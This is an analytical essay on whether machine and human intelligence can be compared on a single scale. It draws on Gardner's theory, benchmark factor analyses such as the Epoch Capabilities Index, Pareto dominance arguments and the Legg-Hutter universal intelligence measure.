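Besides Gardner's theory, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cites vision as a reason to doubt that people have one general intelligence. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing and seems to require intelligence, but it's unclear why this ability should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles. A definition of general intelligence that excludes vision ignores much of what human minds do, but including it again raises the problem of how to weight different abilities.

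Gardner's theory is weak support for this argument because people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold. But the argument can stand without his theory. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept the positive manifold, explain it by mutualism or process overlap, and still deny that a single faculty produces it. They also write that the puzzle solving in IQ tests correlates, at best, with a wider capacity "in one species", and this limit holds whatever turns out to be true of people.

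In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) build on Gardner's theory to propose "Artificial Multiple Intelligences" in place of AGI. They quote his 1987 remark about people's "very jagged cognitive profiles" and compare Google's search engine, which is superb at recall and little else, to a savant. Their concept applies to a whole system, including models, tools, memory, human overseers and the organization around them. They list ten signs of Artificial Multiple Intelligences, and the more of them a system has, the stronger the case that it qualifies. One is the ability to apply a lesson in an unfamiliar setting, like a bear in Yosemite that learns to open one kind of trash can and then works out the latches on others. Others include pursuing long tasks while accepting correction, resisting manipulation and operating within the law.

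The list has little to do with Gardner's eight. Music and movement are missing, and some entries, such as giving reasons that an auditor can check, concern how well a system fits into institutions more than how able it is. Fletcher and Khan argue reasonably that one model's benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability. But their concept gives no reason to doubt that superintelligence is possible, and if anything it makes the idea easier to defend, because a system made of many parts can use one model where another is weak and so need not share any single model's weaknesses.

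Gardner has been much less skeptical about machines than the people who cite him. In an interview with Hess (2026), in *Howard Gardner*, he recalled that he was not thinking about computers when he first presented the theory and was only trying to replace the single IQ score. In 2024, Gardner and colleagues considered AI under each of the eight intelligences. They judged that language models already matched or exceeded people in the linguistic and logical-mathematical ones, and that suitable programs and robots could show musical, spatial, bodily and naturalist intelligence. They were more cautious about the two personal intelligences. Programs can negotiate and act as therapists, but a program that describes its own feelings may be like an actor who feigns misery. This doubt mainly concerns inner experience, and a machine without inner experience could still negotiate better than a person.

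They expect AI eventually to show the "full gamut" of human, animal and plant intelligences, and possibly some that people cannot imagine. By August 2026 Gardner was telling Hess that AI will handle disciplined, synthesizing and creative thinking so well that people will be able to choose whether to do it themselves. He wants respect and ethics to remain human responsibilities, which is a view about what people should delegate to machines.

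Keinanen (2025), a former professional dancer who studied under Gardner, suggests in *AI and Kinesthetic Intelligence* that none of the other intelligences can exist without the bodily one, which language models lack. This suggestion undercuts Gardner's theory, since intelligences that all depend on the body are not independent. Any advantage the body gives people over AI may also be temporary, as Keinanen thinks that humanoid robots may one day outshine people, with movements that "may be flawless".

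### From people to machines

The general factor, *g*, describes differences between people, who have brains of the same basic design and grow up over similar lengths of time. People who are quick at arithmetic tend to have large vocabularies, but a pocket calculator is quick at arithmetic and has no vocabulary. An ability that everyone has to the same degree adds nothing to the factor, however important it is, because factor analysis uses only differences. Nearly everyone can recognize a chair, so testing this would be useless for measuring *g* in people, although engineers found it very hard to build machines that could do it. A high IQ score is therefore much weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than of a person's.

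Factor analysis offers a principled way to weight people's abilities, according to how strongly each one correlates with the rest. This partly answers the complaint that every choice of weights is arbitrary. A model that used such weights would be a more defensible measure of human intelligence than one with made-up weights. But the weights come from how human scores vary together, so there is no special reason to apply them to a machine whose strengths combine differently.

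Critics who start from multiple intelligences have a harder problem, because even if Gardner is right and all eight intelligences are completely independent, that would not prevent a machine from surpassing people in all of them. If a machine's level in each were a random draw from the human range, it would beat a randomly chosen person in all eight only once in 256 tries. But engineers don't draw abilities at random. They can work on each one until it passes the human level, and nothing in Gardner's theory implies that success with one makes the next harder. Even among people, Gardner observes, some have "a multitude of talents", and his example is Leonardo da Vinci.

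To show that a machine cannot lead in everything, a critic has to establish that more of one ability means less of another. Kelly's prediction that no machine will outdo people at everything relies on such trade-offs. Gardner's theory cannot support it, because the theory treats abilities as independent, and if musical and mathematical ability are independent, being good at music is no obstacle to being good at mathematics. Human test scores don't support the prediction either, since they are nearly all positively correlated. They can't refute it, though, because abilities can be correlated across people even if each person faces trade-offs between them. Rich households, for example, tend to have both bigger houses and better cars, yet each household has to choose how much to spend on which.

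Whether abilities are independent affects how AI systems improve. If abilities reinforce one another, as in mutualism, training a system in mathematics might also make it better at planning or at reading a contract. Otherwise, developers will have to improve each ability separately, and systems will stay uneven across abilities for longer. Human test scores can't show which is true of AI, because the answer depends on how abilities interact in AI systems.

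## Whether AI systems' abilities rise and fall together

AI companies and outside evaluators have tested hundreds of language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, covering everything from school arithmetic to repairing software. A model's score on one benchmark is a fairly good guide to its score on another, which would not be the case if the tasks drew on separate abilities. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Two benchmarks of the same type, such as coding, agreed only slightly more (0.79) than two of different types (0.68).

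These figures make it harder to treat as obvious that AI has many independent dimensions. They damage that view less than they seem to, because much of the correlation has ordinary causes, and even a perfect correlation between abilities would not show how models compare with people.

### How a table of scores shrinks to a few numbers

Principal component analysis can be applied to AI systems' benchmark scores as it is to people's test scores. The scores go in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variance. Subtracting what it predicts and repeating the search on the remainder gives the second component, and so on. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variance, one number per model is enough to rebuild most of the table.

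Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis used the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. If the five benchmarks were unrelated and the sample were large, it would account for little more than 20 percent. In tests of people, it usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

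Ilić and Gignac had already found a strong first factor in 2024, which accounted for about 66 percent of the variance across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, they preferred to call what the models had "achievement" rather than "intelligence" because the scores resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

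The Epoch Capabilities Index condenses a model's benchmark results into a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Their main difficulty was that most models have never taken most tests. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations. Exam boards face a similar difficulty when they compare students who sat different papers, and the solution is similar too. The score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows the formula

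$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.

A single number per model is compatible with very different scores on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, both 145.4 on the index. Scores rise steeply with a model's index number on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and more gradually on WeirdML. A model at 140 should score 25 percent on ARC-AGI and 39 percent on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72 and 59 percent.

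But the slopes are always positive, so the formula predicts that the model with the higher capability will score higher on every benchmark. If two models each beat the other on some benchmarks, that shows up only as errors in the formula's predictions.

The errors are moderate. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for an average of 71 percent of the variation between models, and on those with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81 percent. This is a fairly easy test, because the formula was fitted to these same scores. Ho and colleagues also compared the index with a measure from the evaluation group METR that they had left out of it. This measure is based on how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85 percent of the variation in it (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62 percent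 for individual benchmarks. That is impressive, though some of the agreement is due to both measures rising with release date. Ho and colleagues don't believe that one number fully describes a model. They chose the simplest version to see whether it would be informative.

The index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch sets the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. Epoch calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering.

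The distances between scores depend on Epoch's formula. Ten more points multiply the odds of success by about eight on ARC-AGI and by about two on WeirdML, whatever the model's starting score. Epoch therefore treats a rise from 100 to 110 as equal to one from 140 to 150, but a different formula could make them unequal. The essay *General capability* argues similarly that a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. The choice of formula affects claims about how fast AI is improving more than it affects the ranking of models.

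### "Claudiness" and other leftovers

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked at the variation in scores that the first component leaves unexplained. It used much of the data behind the index but only benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance, much less than Krakauer's 90 percent, probably because the benchmarks were more varied and included tests of watching video and operating a computer. The benchmarks that contributed most to this component all had positive weights of similar size.

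The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out long tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' scores in each subject with their general scores. Recent models still did better at software than their general scores predict. In mathematics, two of them, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were within a point of their general scores, while earlier models had lagged further behind.

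What remains after removing the first component is not necessarily evidence of trade-offs, which Kelly needs for his prediction that no machine will beat people at everything. Krakauer comes close to treating it as such evidence. He removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten correlations between them were then negative, with all ten averaging −0.24. He described part of this pattern as a "trade-off structure" in the models.

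The average, at least, is an artifact. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. What remains must add up to about zero for every model. If five columns add up to zero in every row and have similar spreads, their average correlation has to be

$$-\frac{1}{5-1} = -0.25$$

whatever the models are like. A student with marks of 95 and 85 also has a "weakness" relative to an average of 90, but nobody would conclude that studying one subject had damaged the other. The leftovers do show which abilities go together most closely. Competition mathematics and advanced science remained positively correlated, as did arithmetic and programming. But trade-offs of the kind Kelly has in mind would have to appear in the original scores, and there the correlations are positive.

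### One ability or many purchases

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

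The history of AI has examples of abilities developing separately and of abilities improving together. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text overtook programs built for specific language tasks. Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become outstanding at mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data for particular industries is better evidence, though they might spend the money even if the training also helped elsewhere.

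A cleaner test would be whether the first component predicts performance on a task unlike anything in the models' training, but outsiders don't know what that training included.

Separate AI abilities would not rule out superintelligence, just as Gardner's separate intelligences would not. Epoch doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many tasks developers can train for, although if abilities rise together only because developers train for many tasks, progress would depend on continued spending.

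### Ordinary causes of correlation

The most obvious confounder is time. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks that include models from several years will rank them in a similar order. To control for this, Krakauer fitted a line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. The first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the distances, so time inflates the correlation but doesn't fully explain it.

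Removing the effect of time does not remove the effect of size, though. OpenAI released GPT-5 on the same day as two cheaper versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and on Epoch's index they score 150, 146 and 141. Releases like this produce positive correlations between abilities even among models of the same date, because the cheaper versions tend to be worse at everything. *A Definition of AGI* cites work by Ilić and Gignac, among others, that found that models' abilities correlate highly with the amount of computation used in training. Some of what looks like general ability may therefore reflect the resources used to build a model. If more resources reliably improve many abilities at once, those abilities still rise together in the sense that matters for forecasting, but this doesn't require a single faculty inside the model.

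Models also share much of their training text and most of their basic design, as Krakauer points out. Developers work to raise their models' scores on popular benchmarks. In the contingent world, this alone could make the scores rise together.

The table also leaves out the narrowest systems, because Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results and a Go program, for example, can't take a test of general knowledge. Epoch warns that specialized models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a model built for programming, scores 96 on the index, while Yi-34B, a general model of about the same size and dated the same day in November 2023, scores 117. The positive correlations therefore apply to general-purpose language models, and they would be weaker in a table with more specialists.

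Krakauer argues that the first component is already weakening as models specialize. On four benchmarks, its share of the variance fell from 92 percent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 80 percent among seven from mid-2024 and 64 percent among the four most recent. The last figure is very weak evidence, because random scores for four models would often give the first component more than half the variance. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the claim.

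### Where the profile is uneven

AI systems' abilities can be very uneven even when the first component is strong. *A Definition of AGI* scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities, each worth up to ten points, and some of the scores changed little between the two models.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
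| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

Nearly two-thirds of the gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. The version of GPT-4 in the table could not take in images or sound, so better training on text would never have raised its vision and hearing scores. OpenAI had to build those abilities in. The project's website still lists only these two models, so the table is current only to 2025.

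Factor analysis uses only the differences between models' scores, so it cannot detect an ability that every model lacks, such as storing long-term memories. The first component could account for all the variance in a set of benchmarks even if every model lacked an ability that any adult has.

Developers can also use a model's strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. For example, a model that cannot form lasting memories can instead reread a long record of earlier work each time it needs it. *A Definition of AGI* calls such workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that they become inefficient and then fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. It recommends publishing a system's score for each ability along with the total. The ADeLe Team, whose evaluation method rates tasks by how much of each ability they demand, argues that an average score over an arbitrary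 mix of tasks is a good guide only if people will use the system on a similar mix. That is unlikely for a general-purpose model.

AI models were still weak at learning from experience in the summer of 2026. That July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a benchmark built on a complex board game to test whether models improve over repeated attempts, and reported that they struggled. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined two models from that spring on a set of unfamiliar computer games. ARC Prize reviewed records of the models' reasoning and found some types of failure in both models and others in only one. Newer models have since scored higher than both on Epoch's index, so these particular failures may already be out of date, but they still show that two models with similar general scores can fail for different reasons.

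### People are not in the table

None of these analyses places people on the same scale as the models. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* states that there is no human baseline and no score that corresponds to AGI. Adding a human baseline would take more than testing volunteers, because the index infers a benchmark's difficulty from how well AI models do on it. If most models failed a test of counting coffee mugs, the test would be rated very difficult, however easy people found it.

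Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 in mathematics and 20, 35 and 50 in reading pictures. The two abilities are perfectly correlated, and a single component accounts for all the variance. If the person from the earlier example, who scored 50 in mathematics and 90 in reading pictures, is included, the correlation falls from 1 to about −0.37. The models still rank in the same order on both abilities, but all three are better than the person at mathematics and worse at reading pictures, so that ranking can't be used to place the person above or below them.

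The benchmark data therefore do not remove Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about using a single scale to compare people with machines, which is where those doubts matter most. A single number is still a rough but useful summary when comparing the models with one another.

The same limit applies to forecasts. Genewein and colleagues call the method behind the index a sound framework for projecting AI progress, which seems reasonable for comparisons with earlier models as long as the trend holds. At 14 points a year, the best models would pass 200 in early 2029. Someone would still have to test a model that scored 200 on counting mugs and learning a board game to find out whether it could beat people at either.

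## Comparing two minds ability by ability

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can still be called smarter than another if it is better in all of them. Ed Felten made this reply to Kevin Kelly on the Princeton CITP blog in 2017, using baseball as an example. Playing center field takes several skills, including running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, and hitting accurately and hard. Every major league center fielder is vastly better than Felten at each of these, so we can tell who the better player is without deciding how much throwing counts against running.

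Felten's comparison works because the gap is wide enough to show up in every skill. Two major leaguers can be much harder to rank, because one may throw better while the other hits harder.

A reader of the blog objected that people know the component skills of center field but may not know those of intelligence. This makes it hard to check whether a machine is ahead in everything. It is less of an obstacle to understanding the claim, since someone who knew only half the skills of baseball would still understand what it means to be better at all of them.

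### Dominance

Write two ability profiles as lists of *n* scores, *a* and *b*. Profile *a* dominates profile *b* if

$$a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every ability } i, \quad \text{and} \quad a_i > b_i \text{ for at least one.}$$

Two profiles are incomparable if each is higher than the other on some ability. Engineers use the same definition for designs with several goals, as *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) explains. A car that is cheaper and better made than another dominates it, while a car that is cheaper but worse made is incomparable with it.

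An ordering like this, which ranks some pairs but not others, is called a partial order. *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026) proposes one for intelligent systems in general, based on how consistently they succeed as their surroundings become more complex.

The standard definitions of superintelligence also compare minds ability by ability, without adding the abilities up into one number. Under the definition in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a machine would have to beat the best human at each intellectual ability by a wide margin. It would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels, although no single person is both. Nick Bostrom's definition also requires a wide margin, but it allows a few exceptions and does not specify which humans the machine must beat.

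Häggström (2021) applies the same idea to increases in a machine's intelligence in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, which defends the argument that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence. He calls intelligence multidimensional and defines an increase as a gain on one or more dimensions without a loss on any other. By this definition, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was an increase on the ten-ability test, since none of the scores fell.

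However, a machine can go through many such increases without surpassing people. Suppose its scores in mathematics and reading pictures go from (5, 1) to (50, 1) to (500, 1). Each version dominates the one before, but all three are incomparable with a person at (4, 3). Häggström's definition also doesn't settle whether a machine becomes more intelligent when an update improves its mathematics but damages its writing.

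### What a change of weights can do

Which of the profiles (9, 3) and (5, 6) ranks higher depends on the weights, as it did for the person and the machine who differed in mathematics and reading pictures. With equal weights, the first profile averages 6 and the second 5.5, but the ranking reverses when the weight on the first ability falls below three-sevenths, or about 43 percent.

No such reversal is possible between (9, 3) and (5, 2). Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove the general rule, where the weights *w* are zero or positive and add up to 1:

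$$\sum_i w_i a_i \ge \sum_i w_i b_i \ \text{ for every choice of weights} \iff a_i \ge b_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

To prove this, first suppose *a* scores at least as high as *b* on every ability. Multiplying both scores on each ability by the same weight preserves that order, and so does adding up the results, so *a*'s total is at least as high as *b*'s. Conversely, suppose *a*'s total is at least as high under every choice of weights. One such choice puts all the weight on a single ability, which makes the total just the score on that ability. So *a* must score at least as high as *b* on that ability, and the same argument applies to each of the others.

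Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that every formula for overall intelligence has an equally plausible rival therefore loses its force when one profile dominates another. As with GPT-5 and GPT-4, the rival formula cannot reverse the ranking unless it penalizes a higher score. Dominance also needs no common unit, so nobody has to decide how many points of mathematics equal one point of reading pictures. As Foster and colleagues point out, anyone can stretch or squeeze the scale for each ability separately without changing which profile dominates, as long as higher scores stay higher.

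Some incomparable pairs are still much easier to rank than others. Foster and colleagues measure a ranking's robustness by dividing the leader's margin under the chosen weights by the sum of that margin and the other profile's largest possible margin under any weights. For (9, 3) and (5, 6) with equal weights, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 3), or 14 percent, so the ranking survives if the weights move up to 14 percent of the way toward any alternative. If the first profile were (90, 5), the figure would be 42/(42 + 1), or 98 percent, and the ranking would reverse only if almost all the weight went to the second ability.

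The computer scientist Stuart Russell notes in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. If so, humans do not dominate chimpanzees, and by Kelly's argument "smarter than a chimpanzee" would be meaningless. Russell takes this as a reason to reject the argument, and the example does show that people ordinarily call one mind smarter than another despite a few exceptions. But unlike dominance, the robustness measure needs a common unit, so a critic could still ask how much short-term memory is worth a given amount of language ability.

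Foster and colleagues also tested the country rankings in the United Nations' 2004 Human Development Index, which combined health, education and living standards. Among 177 countries, 69.7 percent of pairs kept the same order under every possible weighting of the three. Among the top ten countries, only four of 45 pairs did. Changing the weights could usually reverse the order of two countries at similar levels, but usually not of two that were far apart.

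### How often one profile dominates another

Critics are right that dominance becomes rare as the number of abilities grows, at least between minds drawn at random from the same population. Suppose two people have eight independent abilities, with no ties. Each person has one chance in 256 of winning on all eight, so the chance that either dominates the other is 2/256, or about 0.8 percent. Allmendinger and colleagues give the general formula for *m* abilities as 1/2^(*m* − 1).

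Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, work out how many dimensions it takes before almost no point in a random sample dominates any other. For a sample of about eight billion, the size of humanity, the threshold is around 66. With 66 independent abilities, we would expect only about one pair of people on Earth in which one was better than the other at everything.

The odds are very different when one side has a general lead. Suppose a machine is ahead of people by an average of *d* standard deviations on each of eight abilities. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread, equal to 15 points on most IQ tests.) Suppose also that machines and people both vary around their own averages with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between them on one ability then has a variance of 2, and the chance that a given machine beats a given person on all eight is

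$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{8}$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The table shows the results, along with the chances when abilities within each group have a correlation of 0.5.

| Machine's average lead on every ability | Chance of leading on all eight, independent abilities | Chance with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 11% |
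| 1 standard deviation | 11% | 36% |
| 2 standard deviations | 52% | 69% |
| 3 standard deviations | 87% | 91% |
| 4 standard deviations | 98.1% | 98.5% |

Positive correlation helps because a machine that wins on one ability is then more likely to win on the next. The increase also occurs with other numbers. By Slepian's inequality, stated in *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026), raising the correlations between normally distributed quantities raises the chance that all of them are positive.

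Correlation also makes the number of abilities matter much less. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that one of two random people dominates the other on *n* abilities is 2/(*n* + 1), or 22 percent for eight abilities and 3 percent for 66. With 66 independent abilities, dominance would be almost impossible. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (2020) proves that at correlations above 0.5, the chance falls only as a power of the number of abilities, not exponentially.

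Even if all the abilities are independent, a modestly larger lead in each offsets the effect of comparing many more abilities. With 100 abilities, a lead of 4 standard deviations gives the machine a 79 percent chance of being better at all of them, and a lead of 5 gives it a 98 percent chance.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the machine leads on average in every ability, which a machine with a jagged profile does not. If it leads by 4 standard deviations on seven independent abilities but trails by 2 on the eighth, its chance of dominating falls from 98 percent to about 8 percent. Making the seven leads larger would hardly help. So the number of dimensions matters less than whether machines stay behind on any of them.

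### The critics' forecast

Kelly predicts that every machine will remain worse than people at something. In his essay on The Technium, he observes that nobody calls Google a superhuman AI, even though its memory exceeds any person's, because people can do many other things better. That is a reason to withhold the label only if the test is dominance (people cannot beat the machine at anything) or something close to it.

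Kelly even describes a mind that would dominate the human one. His essay lists two dozen possible minds that would be superior to people in some way. The first, which he calls the easiest to imagine, is a mind like a human's that answers faster. Like Scott Aaronson's sped-up Einstein, it would be faster than the original and equal to it in everything else. Kelly could answer that nobody will build one, since he argues elsewhere that a very humanlike mind needs very humanlike tissue to run on. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, not about what "smarter" means.

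Chilson and Schwitzgebel are also making a forecast when they expect people to keep some advantages. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* gives three reasons why AI is unlikely to replicate every human capacity: differences in architecture, limits in data, and limits in optimization. The two limits are better reasons than architecture, because an ability may well lag for years if nobody can collect examples of it or measure success at it. However, developers try to remove limits of this kind.

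Evidence can count for or against a forecast, but no experiment could show that an incoherent phrase applies to something. The change also makes the objection harder to defend in one respect, because Kelly's prediction has no end date. It therefore requires a permanent obstacle, and a single machine that overcame it would prove him wrong.

The two sides expect much the same thing in the near term. Felten predicted that people might live for quite a while with machines that are ahead on some aspects of intelligence and behind on others. He wrote that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will surpass people gradually, in more and more dimensions. He and Kelly disagree about whether the last human advantages will disappear.

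### "Virtually all" and the choice of list

A few lasting human advantages would rule out dominance but not necessarily superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) illustrates his definition by contrasting a hypothetical machine that beats people in 17 of 20 domains with a savant that beats them in only two. Each machine is better than people in some domains and worse in others, so a test for dominance gives the same result for both. Bostrom's definition distinguishes them only by counting the domains in which each machine is better.

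The count depends on how finely someone divides the domains. If each of the three domains where people lead were split into ten, and people led in all the parts, the same machine would be ahead in 17 of 47 domains, or 36 percent, which few would call "virtually all". The definition brings back some of the arbitrariness that dominance avoids. Dividing domains more finely, or adding new ones, can end a machine's dominance over people, but it can never turn an incomparable pair into one where the machine dominates.

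The comparison also depends on which abilities are on the list. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) suggests that if intelligence means average performance across all possible problems, AI might already have been smarter than any human in 2020. Most of those problems interest nobody. Bostrom limits the list to "domains of interest", and Genewein and colleagues limit it to tasks and domains "of human interest and activity".

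Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rightly call such a list anthropocentric. But the bias mostly favors people, who developed many of these activities around things they could do. A neutral list would add tasks that people do badly, such as navigating by echolocation or calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A machine that led on the human list would have done so despite this bias.

Even if the list is limited to human activities, people can disagree about what belongs on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count grasping objects with five fingers as something that requires intelligence, while many AI researchers restrict general intelligence to "cognitive" tasks and treat robotics separately. A system that wrote better proofs, novels and legal briefs than anyone but could not tie a shoelace might be superintelligent on one list and not on the other. Unless they stated which list they meant,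 two people could agree on everything the system can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

A sensible list of abilities has to exclude some items. For example, each person is better than everyone else at remembering their own childhood from the inside. If that counted as a domain, no machine could ever dominate a person, and for the same reason no major leaguer could dominate Felten.

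## Formal measures that turn all tasks into one number

Comparing minds ability by ability doesn't rank them when each is better at something, and someone still has to choose which abilities to compare. Some computer scientists have tried to solve both problems by including every possible task and using a general principle to set the weight of each. If this worked, it would answer the objection that every choice of weights is arbitrary.

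### The Legg-Hutter score

The best-known attempt is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It condenses experts' informal definitions of intelligence into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then expresses each part of that definition mathematically.

An agent here is anything that acts, such as a chess program or a person pressing buttons. It chooses an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. An intelligent agent would also eventually notice if the coins were biased, and change its guess.

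The score of an agent *π* is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

*E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the rewards add up to at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in environment *μ*. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a short program can print it in a loop, but a typical random string of that length has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

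Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial exists that fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. Because simple environments get more weight, agents that prefer simple explanations do well on average.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for their weights. Simplicity may be a good guide to which world one is in, but it doesn't seem to follow that doing well in simple worlds is a larger part of being intelligent.

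The score gives sensible results in easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, since it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

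No computer can run AIXI, and none can compute the score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter also do not know where people would fall on the scale. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specializes in processing information from the human senses. So even if everyone accepted the formula, no one could yet use it to determine whether a particular machine was smarter than a person.

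### DeepMind's continuum

*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper that Legg and Hutter both worked on, uses the score to support the idea of a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. The paper describes this use as "not literal". It does not calculate a score for any system, and relies only on the idea that general intelligence comes in degrees, with a theoretical maximum.

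They add that the score could rise smoothly with computing power, given ideal algorithms. This is consistent with jagged profiles, because a total can rise steadily while its parts rise unevenly. But it also means that we can predict little from the continuum about which abilities a future system will have. Even AIXI, at the top of the continuum, may score lower than a more specialized system on a particular benchmark.

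Genewein and colleagues suggest that readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad could limit the set to tasks of "current and future human interest". One could exclude all other tasks, which would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI, or give them less weight. The suggestion is reasonable, but it brings back the problem the formula was supposed to remove, because someone has to decide what interests humans and how much.

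### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess in a few bits, while a more basic one needs the full rules. The language is set by the computer that runs the programs, called the reference machine. Legg and Hutter's formula does not specify which reference machine to use.

Suppose only two environments matter. On one reference machine, their shortest programs are 1 bit and 3 bits long, which gives them weights of 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are reversed.

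| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Agent A is almost twice as intelligent as agent B on one machine and less than half as intelligent on the other, although neither agent has changed.

Changing the machine changes *K* by no more than the length of a translator program, because any general-purpose computer can use such a program to imitate any other. This limit is usually offered as reassurance, but it still allows large changes in the weights because *K* is an exponent in the formula. A 2-bit translator is enough to change a weight by a factor of four, as in the table, and a 100-bit translator could change it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine can change the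 ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

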